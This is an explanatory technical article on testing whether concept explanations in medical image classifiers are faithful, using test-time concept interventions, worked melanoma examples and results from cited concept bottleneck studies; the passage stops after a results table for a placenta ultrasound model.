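# Testing whether concept explanations are faithful by intervening on concepts: metrics and pitfalls in medical image classifiers

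## Concept explanations, and what it means for one to be faithful

A concept explanation explains an image classifier's output in terms of named clinical findings. An ordinary deep neural network turns the pixels of a skin photograph or a chest X-ray directly into a diagnosis, and doctors can't interpret the numbers it computes on the way. A concept-based classifier also scores findings such as a blue-whitish veil on a mole or fluid around a lung, and its developers offer those scores as the reasons for the diagnosis. Whether the model bases its diagnosis on those scores is a factual question. Researchers often study it by changing the scores in a trained model and recomputing the diagnosis, which they call a test-time intervention.

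### From image to diagnosis

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model, which took its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). For example, suppose a model for dermoscopy images, which are photographs of skin taken through a magnifying, illuminated lens, has three concepts that dermatologists look for when they suspect melanoma: a blue-whitish veil, irregular streaks and an atypical pigment network. *CBVLM* (2025), a paper on concept-based classification with vision-language models, describes the veil as an opaque, hazy area on the lesion, the streaks as projections at the lesion's edge that vary in length and thickness, and the network as a mesh of brown lines with uneven widths and uneven holes.

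The concept encoder, usually a large neural network, takes the image and outputs one concept score per finding, say 0.9 for the veil, 0.8 for the streaks and 0.3 for the pigment network. Only these three scores go on to the head, the part of the model that turns them into a diagnosis. If the head is a logistic regression with weights of 2, 1.5 and 1 and a constant of −2 (invented figures), the weighted sum is 1.3 and the probability of melanoma is 0.79. If we replace the veil's score with 0, keep the other two scores and rerun the head, the sum falls to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38.

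The prediction is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $x$ is the image, $g$ the encoder and $f$ the head. The head never receives $x$, so the image can affect the diagnosis only through the scores. Koh and colleagues tested this design on 36,369 knee X-ray data points, using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, to predict a four-level arthritis grade. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task, with a root mean square error of 0.42 to 0.44 of a grade, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, it misclassified 20 to 24% of birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network.

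Some models that output concepts lack this structure. A network can predict the concepts and the diagnosis side by side from the same image. Koh and colleagues point out that editing a concept in such a network does not change the diagnosis. The concepts may therefore be accurate without contributing to the diagnosis.

### How developers train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the experts' concept labels from images, while the head learns separately to predict the diagnosis from those same expert labels. In sequential training, developers fit the encoder first and then train the head on the encoder's own outputs, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimizing

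$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

where $L_Y$ penalizes wrong diagnoses, $L_{C_j}$ penalizes wrong scores for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero the concepts drop out and an ordinary network remains. As it grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training.

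These choices affect what an intervention means. An independently trained head is trained only on true concept values but receives estimates in use, a mismatch that *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes for its own base model. Setting a concept to 1 or 0 gives such a head the kind of input it was trained on. Joint training also adjusts the encoder to improve the diagnosis, so a concept score can drift away from its label where that makes the diagnosis more accurate. This freedom reduced errors on the bird photographs, where the joint model misclassified 19.9% of birds and the other two bottlenecks about 24%.

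Scores also come in different forms. A binary score is 0 or 1, a probability can take any value between them, and a logit is the logarithm of the odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 0.5 becomes a logit of 0, and one of 0.9 becomes about 2.2. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard" for independently trained models with binary scores and "soft" for jointly trained models with probabilities, and both terms are common. Logits are harder to intervene on because no finite logit represents certainty that a finding is present.

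### Faithful, plausible, accurate

Surveys usually separate post-hoc explanations, which a second method produces for a finished network, from explanations that are part of the model's own computation. Concept bottleneck models provide the second kind. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 200 papers in *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, and one reason they gave for building explanations into the model is that post-hoc ones may not match what the network does. That is a fair reason to prefer the design, but it does not show that any given model's explanations are faithful. Writing about language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. Their example was attention weights, which researchers had taken for built-in explanations until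 later experiments cast doubt on this.

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it describes what produced the model's output, from its plausibility, which is how reasonable it seems to a human expert. Both differ from accuracy, which is whether the model's diagnosis is right. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), defines plausibility so that it does not depend on the model being correct.

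The skin model shows that a correct diagnosis, a convincing explanation and a faithful explanation can each occur without the others. Suppose a melanoma has an obvious veil and the report to the doctor cites the veil, but the head gives the veil a weight of zero and the prediction came entirely from the streaks. The diagnosis is correct, but the explanation is false, even though it is convincing. If the head had instead learned a negative weight for the veil, "The veil lowered the probability of melanoma" would be a faithful account of a bad model, though a dermatologist would find it absurd. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong diagnosis, for instance when the encoder gives a harmless mole a veil score of 0.9. The explanation is most useful in this case, because the doctor can look at the mole and see no veil.

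That use depends on faithfulness. *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains that doctors judge an explanation by whether it looks reasonable and then decide how far to trust the diagnosis. If the explanation does not describe the model, they may reject a correct diagnosis because a poor explanation method made it look unreasonable, or accept a wrong one because the explanation looked good. The guidelines, which draw on a study with 30 neurosurgeons, therefore put truthfulness (their word for faithfulness) before plausibility. Explanations should then be plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong.

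There is less agreement on how to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the measurement should not involve human judgment of an explanation's quality, since a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also argue against scoring explanations by correct answers, because a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Much of the work on concept models is hard to reconcile with this second rule. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes the usual criterion, intervenability, as whether diagnoses improve when the model receives the true concepts, and treats it as a test of whether the model uses concepts correctly. The head with the negative veil weight uses the veil consistently but would fail this test, even though an explanation that reported the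 negative weight would be faithful. A rise in accuracy after correction is therefore evidence both that the model uses the concepts and that it uses them in a way that makes medical sense, and separating the two takes further measurements.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information, and so to fail on some inputs. They therefore call for assessing how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which cases. There is still no agreed scale for this. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), treats faithfulness as an open validation problem in which different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. In medical imaging, *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of 124 studies, found few standardized protocols for evaluating explanations.

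### Three links in one "because"

The explanation "The model predicted melanoma because of the blue-whitish veil" contains three claims, and any one can be false while the other two are true.

One requirement is that the finding in the image sets the score. The encoder must output 0.9 because of the veil itself, not because of something that tends to accompany veils. High concept accuracy does not establish this. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder that relies on spurious correlations can still perform well on a skewed validation set. Espinosa Zarlenga cites saliency-map work by Margeloiu and colleagues in which accurate concept predictions did not depend only on the parts of the image showing the concept.

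Another is that the score measures only the concept it is named after. A score can respond to the veil and also carry other information about the diagnosis, a problem known as leakage. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so training may encode some of that information in the grade score. A clinician who then corrects the grade changes the recommendation in a way unrelated to tumor grade itself.

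The remaining claim is that the score drives the diagnosis. A strict bottleneck guarantees that the scores together determine the output, but it doesn't show which scores mattered or by how much. With a linear head, the weights would show this. The head in the knee X-ray model was a small three-layer network, whose weights are much harder to interpret. An intervention works equally well with either kind of head.

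An intervention on the scores directly affects only this step from score to diagnosis, because the experimenter overwrites the encoder's output, however the encoder produced it. If the encoder had computed its 0.9 from a stray hair instead of a veil, the probability of melanoma would still have dropped from 0.79 to 0.38, but the clinician's sentence would be false. Koh and colleagues expect interventions to be meaningful only to the extent that the predicted concepts align with the true ones, and an experimenter has to check that alignment separately.

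### Why intervene at all

For the step it does test, an intervention is better evidence than a correlation. Lesions with a veil may often also have irregular streaks. Across a thousand patients, the veil score would then correlate with the predicted probability of melanoma even if the head used the streak score and not the veil score. Setting the veil score by hand while keeping the streak score fixed breaks the association between the two scores.

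Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, showed the difference in a small experiment. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Given enough training data, the network learned to ignore color. Its prediction stayed the same when they changed only a bar's color, so the causal effect of color was zero. But TCAV, a post-hoc method that looks for concepts in a network's internal activations, gave color an importance score of 1.0, probably because color and class were strongly correlated in the data. The experiment used toy images, so it is weak evidence of how often TCAV goes wrong in practice, but it shows that a concept can get a top score without affecting the network's predictions.

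The quantity they computed by recoloring is

$$E[f(I)\mid do(C=1)] - E[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

the average change in the output of the whole classifier $f$ when someone makes concept $C$ present in the image $I$ instead of absent. The "do" marks an act of setting, as opposed to a selection of images in which the concept happens to be present. Goyal and colleagues note that the path from image to output is open to inspection, whereas the process by which concepts give rise to an image is mostly unknown, so that outside toy data they had to approximate the edit with a generative model. A concept bottleneck spares the experimenter this difficulty. Nobody has to paint a convincing veil onto a photograph, because the veil has a number and the number can take any value. The price is that the edit starts halfway along the chain, after the encoder.

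Heatmaps, which color the regions of an image that supposedly mattered most, offer weaker evidence for a different reason. A doctor cannot tell from a heatmap over the middle of a mole whether the veil or the pigment network counted, since both may lie there. Evaluators often check a heatmap against the region an expert would mark. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of pneumonia, where the heatmap should highlight the part of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of disease, and correctly describes this as a test of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, which can be tested by erasing those parts and seeing whether the prediction changes. This test is also an intervention. When Jin and colleagues tested 16 common heatmap methods on two medical imaging tasks, the methods fell short on both truthfulness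 and informative plausibility.

### Causes in the model and causes in the patient

Intervening on a concept score supports a causal claim about the model. Koh and colleagues state that they intervene on the predicted concept inside the model, "not on that concept in reality". Suppose, as in their example, that swelling accompanies severe knee arthritis but does not cause it. Inducing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis, yet a model can predict arthritis well from a swelling score, and replacing a mistaken score with the true value can improve the prediction. Improved accuracy after a correction is therefore not evidence that the concept helps cause the disease.

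In skin cancer, the causal order in the world can be the reverse of the order in the model. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, treat a biopsy-confirmed melanoma as a cause of how the lesion looks. The disease produces the blue-white veil, whereas in the model the veil score produces the diagnosis. They determine the direction by asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. It would not have changed a laboratory result, but it might have changed a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", reached by eye. The same photograph can therefore be an effect of one label and a cause of another, depending on how the label was obtained, but in both cases the model computes the score from the image and the diagnosis from the score.

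Confusing the two kinds of cause leads to errors in both directions. A drop from 0.79 to 0.38 when the veil score goes to zero does not mean that a patient without a veil has half the risk. Nor is a textbook association between veils and melanoma evidence that a particular model uses its veil score. In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) distinguish explaining a model from explaining the data it processes. They still regard the two tasks as interwoven, because a model takes on the biases of whoever collected and labeled its data. A faithful explanation will reproduce those biases, and a doctor who reads it as a statement about disease will mistake them for medical facts.

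## How a concept is changed at test time

A test-time intervention can change one concept score or several at once. For a model with $k$ concepts and scores $\hat{c} = g(x)$, the experimenter chooses a subset $S$ of the concepts and a new value $v_i$ for each concept in $S$, leaves the other scores as they were, and reruns the head:

$$\tilde{c}_i = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ \hat{c}_i & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \hat{y}_S = f(\tilde{c})$$

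In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) write the operation this way for correction, where each new value is the expert's label, $v_i = c_i$. Removal sets the score to 0 whatever the image shows, and corruption sets it to the wrong label, $1 - c_i$.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) caution in *Learning to Receive Help* that a concept intervention is different from an intervention in a causal model. They compare it to a system that asks an expert for the values of a few inputs. The comparison fits correcting a concept better than removing one by setting its score to zero, since zero may not match anything an expert would say about the image.

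### A worked example

Take a new head for the three dermoscopy concepts, again with invented figures:

$$\text{melanoma logit} = -2 + 1.5\,c_{\text{veil}} + 2\,c_{\text{streaks}} + 1\,c_{\text{network}}$$

For one lesion the encoder outputs 0.8 for the blue-whitish veil, 0.2 for irregular streaks and 0.7 for an atypical network. The logit is 0.3 and the probability of melanoma is 0.574. A dermatologist who looks at the same lesion sees a veil and irregular streaks but considers the network normal, so the expert's labels are 1, 1 and 0. Editing one concept at a time gives these probabilities:

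| Concept edited | Removal | Correction | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-whitish veil (label 1) | 0.289 | 0.646 | 0.289 |
| Irregular streaks (label 1) | 0.475 | 0.870 | 0.475 |
| Atypical network (label 0) | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.646 |

When labels are 0 or 1, removing a finding is the same as corrupting its score if the finding is present and correcting its score if the finding is absent. Removing a rare finding from every image in a dataset therefore mostly corrects scores.

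The effect of removing a concept also depends on its original score. Streaks have the largest weight in this head, but removing them lowers the probability by only 0.10, compared with 0.29 for the veil, because the encoder had given them a score of 0.2. The drop measures how much a score contributed to the diagnosis of this lesion, rather than how strongly the head would respond if the score were different.

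### What a zero means

The head in the example takes probabilities, where 0 means that the finding is absent. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, which means that the encoder is undecided. Suppose the encoder outputs logits, the model converts them to probabilities before the head, and the experimenter "removes" a concept by setting its logit to 0. Removing the veil would then give a melanoma probability of 0.463 instead of 0.289. Removing the streaks would raise the melanoma probability from 0.574 to 0.711, because the edit raises the streak score from 0.2 to 0.5. A reader who doesn't know the encoding could wrongly conclude that streaks count against melanoma in this model.

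Corrections on the logit scale need a finite stand-in for certainty. Koh and colleagues used the encoder's own outputs on the training images, setting the logit to their 95th percentile for a finding that was present and to their 5th percentile for one that was absent. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, state the rule in terms of probabilities, which they then convert to logits:

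$$p_i^{\text{int}} = (1 - c_i)\,q_{0.05}^{(i)} + c_i\,q_{0.95}^{(i)}$$

where $q_{0.05}^{(i)}$ and $q_{0.95}^{(i)}$ are the two percentiles for concept $i$. This rule can go wrong for rare findings. If only 3% of the training images show a finding and the encoder ranks them correctly, the 95th percentile falls among images without it, and a "correction" to present may insert a score that stands for absent. It can also go wrong when the encoder is already very sure. An encoder that gives a veil 0.99 when the 95th percentile is 0.97 will have its score lowered by an expert who confirms the veil.

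Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, separate the choice of concept, which they call the policy, from the choice of value, which they call the strategy. They compared several strategies on bird photographs by the area under the intervention curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A higher area means better accuracy over the whole sequence of corrections. For an ordinary bottleneck with concepts corrected in random order, the strategy made little difference, with areas from 0.885 to 0.893. For one of their own models, setting probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95 gave 0.885, but the percentile rule gave only 0.780 with the same kind of order. They had trained that model on simulated corrections with values close to 0 and 1, which may be why the percentile rule worked less well.

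Binary scores avoid the problem of choosing a value, but they also change which corrections have an effect. If the example model rounded its scores to 1, 0 and 1, correcting the veil would change nothing because its score would already match the label. With probabilities, the same correction moves the diagnosis from 0.574 to 0.646, even though the encoder had already classified the veil correctly. The number of concepts corrected, the horizontal axis of an intervention curve, therefore includes many concepts that the encoder had already classified correctly when scores are probabilities.

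A related error is to write 0 when the expert can't tell. Shin and colleagues used only bird images for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so intervening should have had no effect. When they set unsure concepts to zero, as is common practice, the error rate rose to more than seven times its starting value. Zero marks a concept as absent, but a wing that is out of view may still be black, and a veil might be hidden under hair or outside the frame. Koh and colleagues had avoided this error by replacing a bird concept only when the relevant part was visible.

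### Models that pass on more than one number per concept

Some designs give the head more information than a single score per finding, usually because the concept set is incomplete. In a concept embedding model the encoder computes two vectors for each concept from the image, $\mathbf{a}_i$ for "present" and $\mathbf{b}_i$ for "absent", along with a probability $\hat{p}_i$. The head receives the mixture

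$$\mathbf{m}_i = \mathbf{b}_i + \hat{p}_i\,(\mathbf{a}_i - \mathbf{b}_i)$$

and an intervention replaces only $\hat{p}_i$. An ordinary bottleneck is the special case in which the two vectors are the fixed numbers 1 and 0. Otherwise both vectors still come from the image after the edit. Two patients whose veil an expert has confirmed can therefore have different vectors in the veil's place, and different diagnoses as a result. Setting $\hat{p}_i$ to 0 does not clear the image information out either, since the head then receives the whole of the "absent" vector, which the encoder also computed from the image. What such an edit removes is the model's verdict on the veil, and the head may still receive other information through the same vector.

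A residual pathway causes a similar problem outside the concepts. The diagnosis becomes $f(\tilde{c}, r(x))$, where $r(x)$ is a set of unnamed numbers that the model computes from the image. In most such models, an edit leaves $r(x)$ unchanged. Koh and colleagues objected that nobody can cleanly intervene on one concept in such a model, because the extra channel may carry evidence about that same concept. If $r(x)$ encodes the bluish haze of the veil, the haze will keep raising the melanoma score after the experimenter sets the veil to 0.

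Marcou and colleagues kept 22 of the 112 concepts in the bird dataset and added residual numbers to the model, along with a mechanism for adjusting those numbers when someone corrects a concept. Corrections still raised accuracy with 20 residual numbers, but with 500, accuracy stayed almost flat as they corrected more concepts, unless they had also trained the model to predict well after corrections. The concept scores were about equally accurate in all versions, so accuracy stayed flat because the head relied little on the concepts. The test therefore exposed explanations that had little to do with the predictions. A partial response to a correction is harder to interpret, because the experimenter can't tell whether the rest of the prediction depends on findings without names or on the edited finding itself.

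### Which concept comes first

Researchers who draw an intervention curve correct concepts one after another, so they have to choose an order. Koh and colleagues used a fixed order for the knee X-rays, which they worked out on validation data, and a random order for the birds. Shin and colleagues compared several rules, each of which gives every concept a selection score $s_i$ and begins with the highest. The random rule draws $s_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1. The uncertainty rule uses the entropy of the concept score, which for a binary concept gives the same ranking as

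$$s_i = \frac{1}{|\hat{c}_i - 0.5|}$$

The expected-change rule considers both answers that the expert might give and weights each by how likely the encoder thinks it is:

$$s_i = (1 - \hat{c}_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{\hat{c}_i = 0}\,\|\,\hat{y}\big) + \hat{c}_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{\hat{c}_i = 1}\,\|\,\hat{y}\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_{\hat{c}_i = 0}$ is the diagnosis after someone sets concept $i$ to 0, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals zero when they match. For the example lesion the rules give these values:

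| Concept | Concept score | Uncertainty | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.042 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.057 |
| Atypical network | 0.7 | 5.0 | 0.026 |

The uncertainty rule starts with the pigment network, and correcting it lowers the probability of melanoma from 0.574 to 0.401. The expected-change rule starts with the streaks, which raises the probability to 0.870, and leaves the pigment network for last. If the lesion is a melanoma and the cutoff is 0.5, the model is wrong after one correction under the uncertainty rule but right under the expected-change rule. Once the expert has corrected all three concepts, the probability is 0.818 regardless of the order. The order therefore affects only the middle of an intervention curve, but the middle is the part that matters in a clinic where a doctor has time to check only two or three findings.

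The effect is large in real data too. On the bird photographs, Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections to halve the error rate when they corrected concepts in random order, and 12 when they started with the most uncertain ones. Starting with the concepts on which the encoder was furthest from the truth worked exceptionally well, but this rule requires the true concept labels in advance, so it is only a benchmark for other rules.

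The expected-change rule biases a test of faithfulness. It first picks the concepts to which the head is most sensitive, so the diagnosis is likely to change early in the sequence even if the head ignores most of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also point out that such rules do not guarantee a shift toward the correct class. They instead trained a model to choose the next concept by imitating an ideal rule that has access to the right answer.

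In practice, the cost of getting a concept's label also matters. On a chest X-ray, a non-expert can often recognize a support device, but some other labels require a radiologist. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* ranks concepts for each image by a weighted sum of uncertainty and expected change, minus the cost of the label, with the weights tuned on validation data. The paper applies this method to chest X-rays, among other images.

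### Single concepts and groups

Some concepts are alternative answers to one question. Koh and colleagues edited bird concepts in groups because "the wing is red" and "the wing is black" both describe wing color, which a person would report in a single answer. Graded medical findings create the same situation when developers split them into several yes-or-no concepts. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* converts ten graded findings on knee X-rays into 40 binary concepts. If a radiologist changes the grade of joint space narrowing and the experimenter switches on the new grade without switching off the old one, the head receives two grades for the same joint.

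Group edits avoid such contradictions, but they change the unit on the horizontal axis from concepts to groups. Shin and colleagues halved the error on the birds by correcting 7 of the 28 groups in order of uncertainty, or 11 in random order. These counts are not comparable with the 12 and 43 single concepts above, because one group can contain several concepts. When they corrected the same number of concepts both ways, group edits were generally less effective than single edits, probably because concepts from the same group provide overlapping information. They also tried sharing a fixed total of corrections across a batch, so that difficult images could receive more, and this did at least as well as giving every image the same number. "Five corrections per image" can therefore refer to concepts or groups, and to a fixed number or an average.

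### Comparing two models

Hoffmann and colleagues' results show how much a comparison between models depends on the order. They took a trained bottleneck for bird photographs and added a module that represents correlations between concepts, which they had trained on simulated corrections. With the most uncertain concepts first, the extended model beat the ordinary one, with an area under the intervention curve of 0.971 against 0.955. In random order the ordinary model won, 0.893 to 0.885. (Their text describes the extended models as ahead in random order as well, which their own table does not bear out for this version.)

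The order affected the area more than the choice of model did. Switching from random to uncertainty order added 0.06 to the ordinary model's area and 0.09 to the extended model's, while the two models never differed by more than 0.02 under the same order. Comparing the ordinary model in uncertainty order with the extended model in random order would show a gap of 0.07 in favor of the ordinary model, almost all of it due to the order. These figures come from one bird dataset, and the gaps may differ on medical images.

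Even with the same uncertainty rule, two models may receive corrections to different concepts on the same image, because the rule ranks concepts by each model's own scores. If one model's uncertainty is better calibrated, the expert will correct its real mistakes sooner, and its curve will rise faster even if its head uses the concepts no better. Better calibration helps a doctor, but it is a property of the encoder. To compare how two heads use their concepts, an experimenter should correct the same concepts in the same order for both models, and average over many random orders.

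### Editing one of several correlated concepts

The intervention formula isolates a single concept by keeping all the other scores fixed. However, clinical findings tend to occur together, and an edit can produce a combination absent from the training data. Suppose every training lesion had either both irregular streaks and an atypical network or neither. In the example head, the two findings together add 3 to the melanoma logit, 2 from the streaks and 1 from the network. A head that assigned all 3 to the streaks, or all 3 to the network, would fit the expert-labeled training data equally well.

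The three heads agree on every combination that occurs in those data but disagree when someone separates the findings. With the veil at 0.8 and the other two concepts at 1, each head gives a melanoma probability of 0.900. Removing the network alone gives 0.769 in the original head, 0.900 in the head that relies on streaks and 0.310 in the head that relies on the network. Each figure is correct for its own head, so the intervention works as a test of that model. But the training data gave no reason to prefer one head over another, and retraining with a different random start could change the result.

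Correcting only some concepts also gives the head an input unlike those it was trained on, because it mixes exact labels with uncertain estimates. Some developers prepare the head for such mixtures by replacing randomly chosen concept scores with their true values during training. Marcou and colleagues did this for 25% of the concepts in the concept embedding models they used for comparison.

### Passing an edit on to related concepts

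Leaving the other scores alone also wastes information. A doctor who reports irregular streaks has given some evidence about the pigment network, and an ordinary bottleneck doesn't use it. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, blame this for much of the effort that corrections require, which in their ordinary bird model meant 13 per image to raise accuracy from about 68% to 90%. Their remedy is a small network $v$ that takes the partly corrected scores and re-estimates the rest:

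$$u(\tilde{c}, S)_i = \begin{cases} v(\tilde{c})_i & \text{if } i \notin S \\ \tilde{c}_i & \text{if } i \in S \end{cases}$$

The second line keeps the expert's values from being overwritten. The developers train $v$ on simulated sequences of corrections, with the expert's concept labels as targets, and can add it to a trained model without changing the encoder or the head. In some of their experiments, adding $v$ reduced the number of corrections needed to reach a given performance by more than 70%.

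Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, use an explicit statistical model. Their encoder outputs a mean logit $\mu_i$ for each concept and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how strongly the concepts' logits vary together. When an expert sets the logits of the concepts in $S$ to $\eta'_S$, the means of the remaining concepts move to

$$\bar{\mu}_{\setminus S} = \mu_{\setminus S} + \Sigma_{\setminus S, S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S)$$

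The expression in parentheses is the difference between the expert's value and the model's estimate, and the covariances determine how much each related concept changes in response. Suppose that in the melanoma model the pigment network's logit moves by half as much as the veil's, and the streaks are unrelated to either. An expert reports that there is no veil, which the model represents as a probability of 0.05 when it updates the other concepts. The veil's logit falls from 1.39 to −2.94, and the pigment network's logit falls by half that distance, which lowers its probability from 0.7 to 0.21. With the veil at 0, the streaks at 0.2 and the pigment network at 0.21, the head gives a melanoma probability of 0.200. Without the update to the pigment network, it would be 0.289.

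The update to the other concepts depends on the value given to the edited one. If an expert confirms a veil that the encoder already rates at 0.99, the percentile rule may lower the veil's logit, and the formula would then lower the related findings as well. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore choose $\eta'_S$ by an optimization that moves a logit only toward the expert's label and keeps it within a region that is plausible given the model's own estimate. Passing edits on to other concepts can still reduce accuracy at first. On a dataset of animal photographs, Marcou and colleagues found that their model's concept scores became slightly less accurate after the first few corrections and recovered later.

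These methods clearly help a doctor who wants a better diagnosis after two or three corrections. But they make it harder to test a single concept, because the change in the diagnosis now includes the effects of every concept that moved. In the example, about a quarter of the fall from 0.574 to 0.200 comes from the network. If the head had given the veil a weight of zero, an ordinary removal would have left the diagnosis unchanged at 0.289, correctly showing that the head ignored the veil score. With the update switched on, the diagnosis would still have fallen to 0.200, and the experimenter might have wrongly concluded that the head used the veil.

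Holding the other scores fixed measures how the diagnosis responds to the veil score itself, though the edit sometimes creates an unfamiliar combination of findings. Letting them change measures the total effect of telling the model there is no veil, including any resulting changes in the other scores. To support a claim that the head based its diagnosis on the veil score, an experimenter needs to hold the other scores fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues' module allows the same edit to be run both ways, because switching it off restores the original bottleneck.

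## Removing concept evidence and watching the diagnosis

Papers on medical concept models often include a short experiment on faithfulness. The researchers pick a threshold, set every concept score above it to zero, rerun the head and measure how well the model still diagnoses. They then lower the threshold to remove more scores. If performance falls along with the threshold, they conclude that the concepts faithfully explain the model's decisions.

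For a threshold $\tau$, the head receives

$$\tilde{c}_i(\tau) = \begin{cases} \hat{c}_i & \text{if } \hat{c}_i \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{c}_i > \tau \end{cases}$$

The set of removed concepts differs from patient to patient, because it depends on each patient's scores. In the melanoma example, the encoder gave 0.8 to the veil, 0.2 to the streaks and 0.7 to the network, and the test runs as follows:

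| Threshold | Scores set to zero | Melanoma probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | 0.574 |
| 0.75 | veil | 0.289 |
| 0.5 | veil, network | 0.168 |
| 0.1 | veil, network, streaks | 0.119 |

If the lesion is a melanoma and the cutoff for the diagnosis is 0.5, the model is right until the veil's score goes to zero and wrong after that. Repeating this for every test image gives a removal curve, which plots performance against the threshold. Most papers measure performance by accuracy or AUC. For two diagnoses, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher melanoma probability than a randomly chosen harmless mole, with ties counting as half. This AUC is unrelated to the area under an intervention curve.

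### Studies that report a falling curve

In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of the test on photographs of animals, birds and everyday objects. They treated lower accuracy after removal as a sign of more faithful concepts. On the bird photographs, accuracy fell to 32.59% for their model and 36.11% for an ordinary concept bottleneck, so their model's concepts were more faithful by this measure.

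They also measured the accuracy of predictions made from the concepts alone, and called this faithfulness. The ordinary bottleneck scored higher on the same birds, 64.17% to 62.59%, so the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders. A strict bottleneck predicts only from concepts, so its score on this measure is its accuracy, which is not the same as faithfulness.

The model of Sarkar and colleagues takes its main prediction from a branch that bypasses the concepts. A second branch, used for explanation, predicts the class from the concepts. Setting concepts to zero changes only the second branch's prediction, so the fall in accuracy applies only to that branch, even though the two branches agreed on 90% to 99% of images before any edit.

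Bie, Luo and Chen (2024) applied the test in *MICA* to a dermatology model whose head is a single linear layer. They trained and evaluated the model on three skin-image datasets. With its bottleneck in place, it diagnosed 82.20% of lesions correctly on Derm7pt, a dermoscopy dataset with seven concepts. Accuracy fell as they lowered the threshold, which they took to show that the predicted concepts faithfully explain the model's decisions. They also changed a single concept in each of two cases. In one, replacing the score for irregular streaks with the expert's label changed the diagnosis from nevus (a mole) to melanoma, which was correct. In the other, setting a correctly detected finding of irregular dots and globules to zero changed the diagnosis from melanoma to nevus, as dermatologists would expect.

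In *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wang, Hou and Chen (2024) extended the test to four datasets: two of skin images, one of 254 breast ultrasound images and one of 2,635 lung nodules cut from CT scans. Their model adds a few unnamed concepts to the named ones, because the named set may be incomplete. Its AUC ranged from about 85% to 94% before removal and dropped to 50% at the lowest thresholds. They wrote that the experiments "affirm the faithfulness of the explanations provided". The curves for the breast and lung images were less regular than those for the skin images. They suggested that the breast dataset was too small for the model to learn concepts robustly, and that graded concepts, which the lung dataset uses, help the diagnosis less than yes-or-no ones.

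Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, took over the procedure from Wang and colleagues. They applied it to placenta accreta spectrum, a dangerous pregnancy complication, with 671 ultrasound scans, three grades of severity and 45 concepts. A vision-language model proposed the concepts and two senior obstetric radiologists confirmed them. The model is a concept embedding model with an added hypergraph, a network that passes information among groups of related concepts. The results were:

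| Threshold | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (nothing removed) | 86.67% | 72.89% |
| 0.8 | 84.14% | 71.26% |
| 0.1 | 70.21% | 56.44% |

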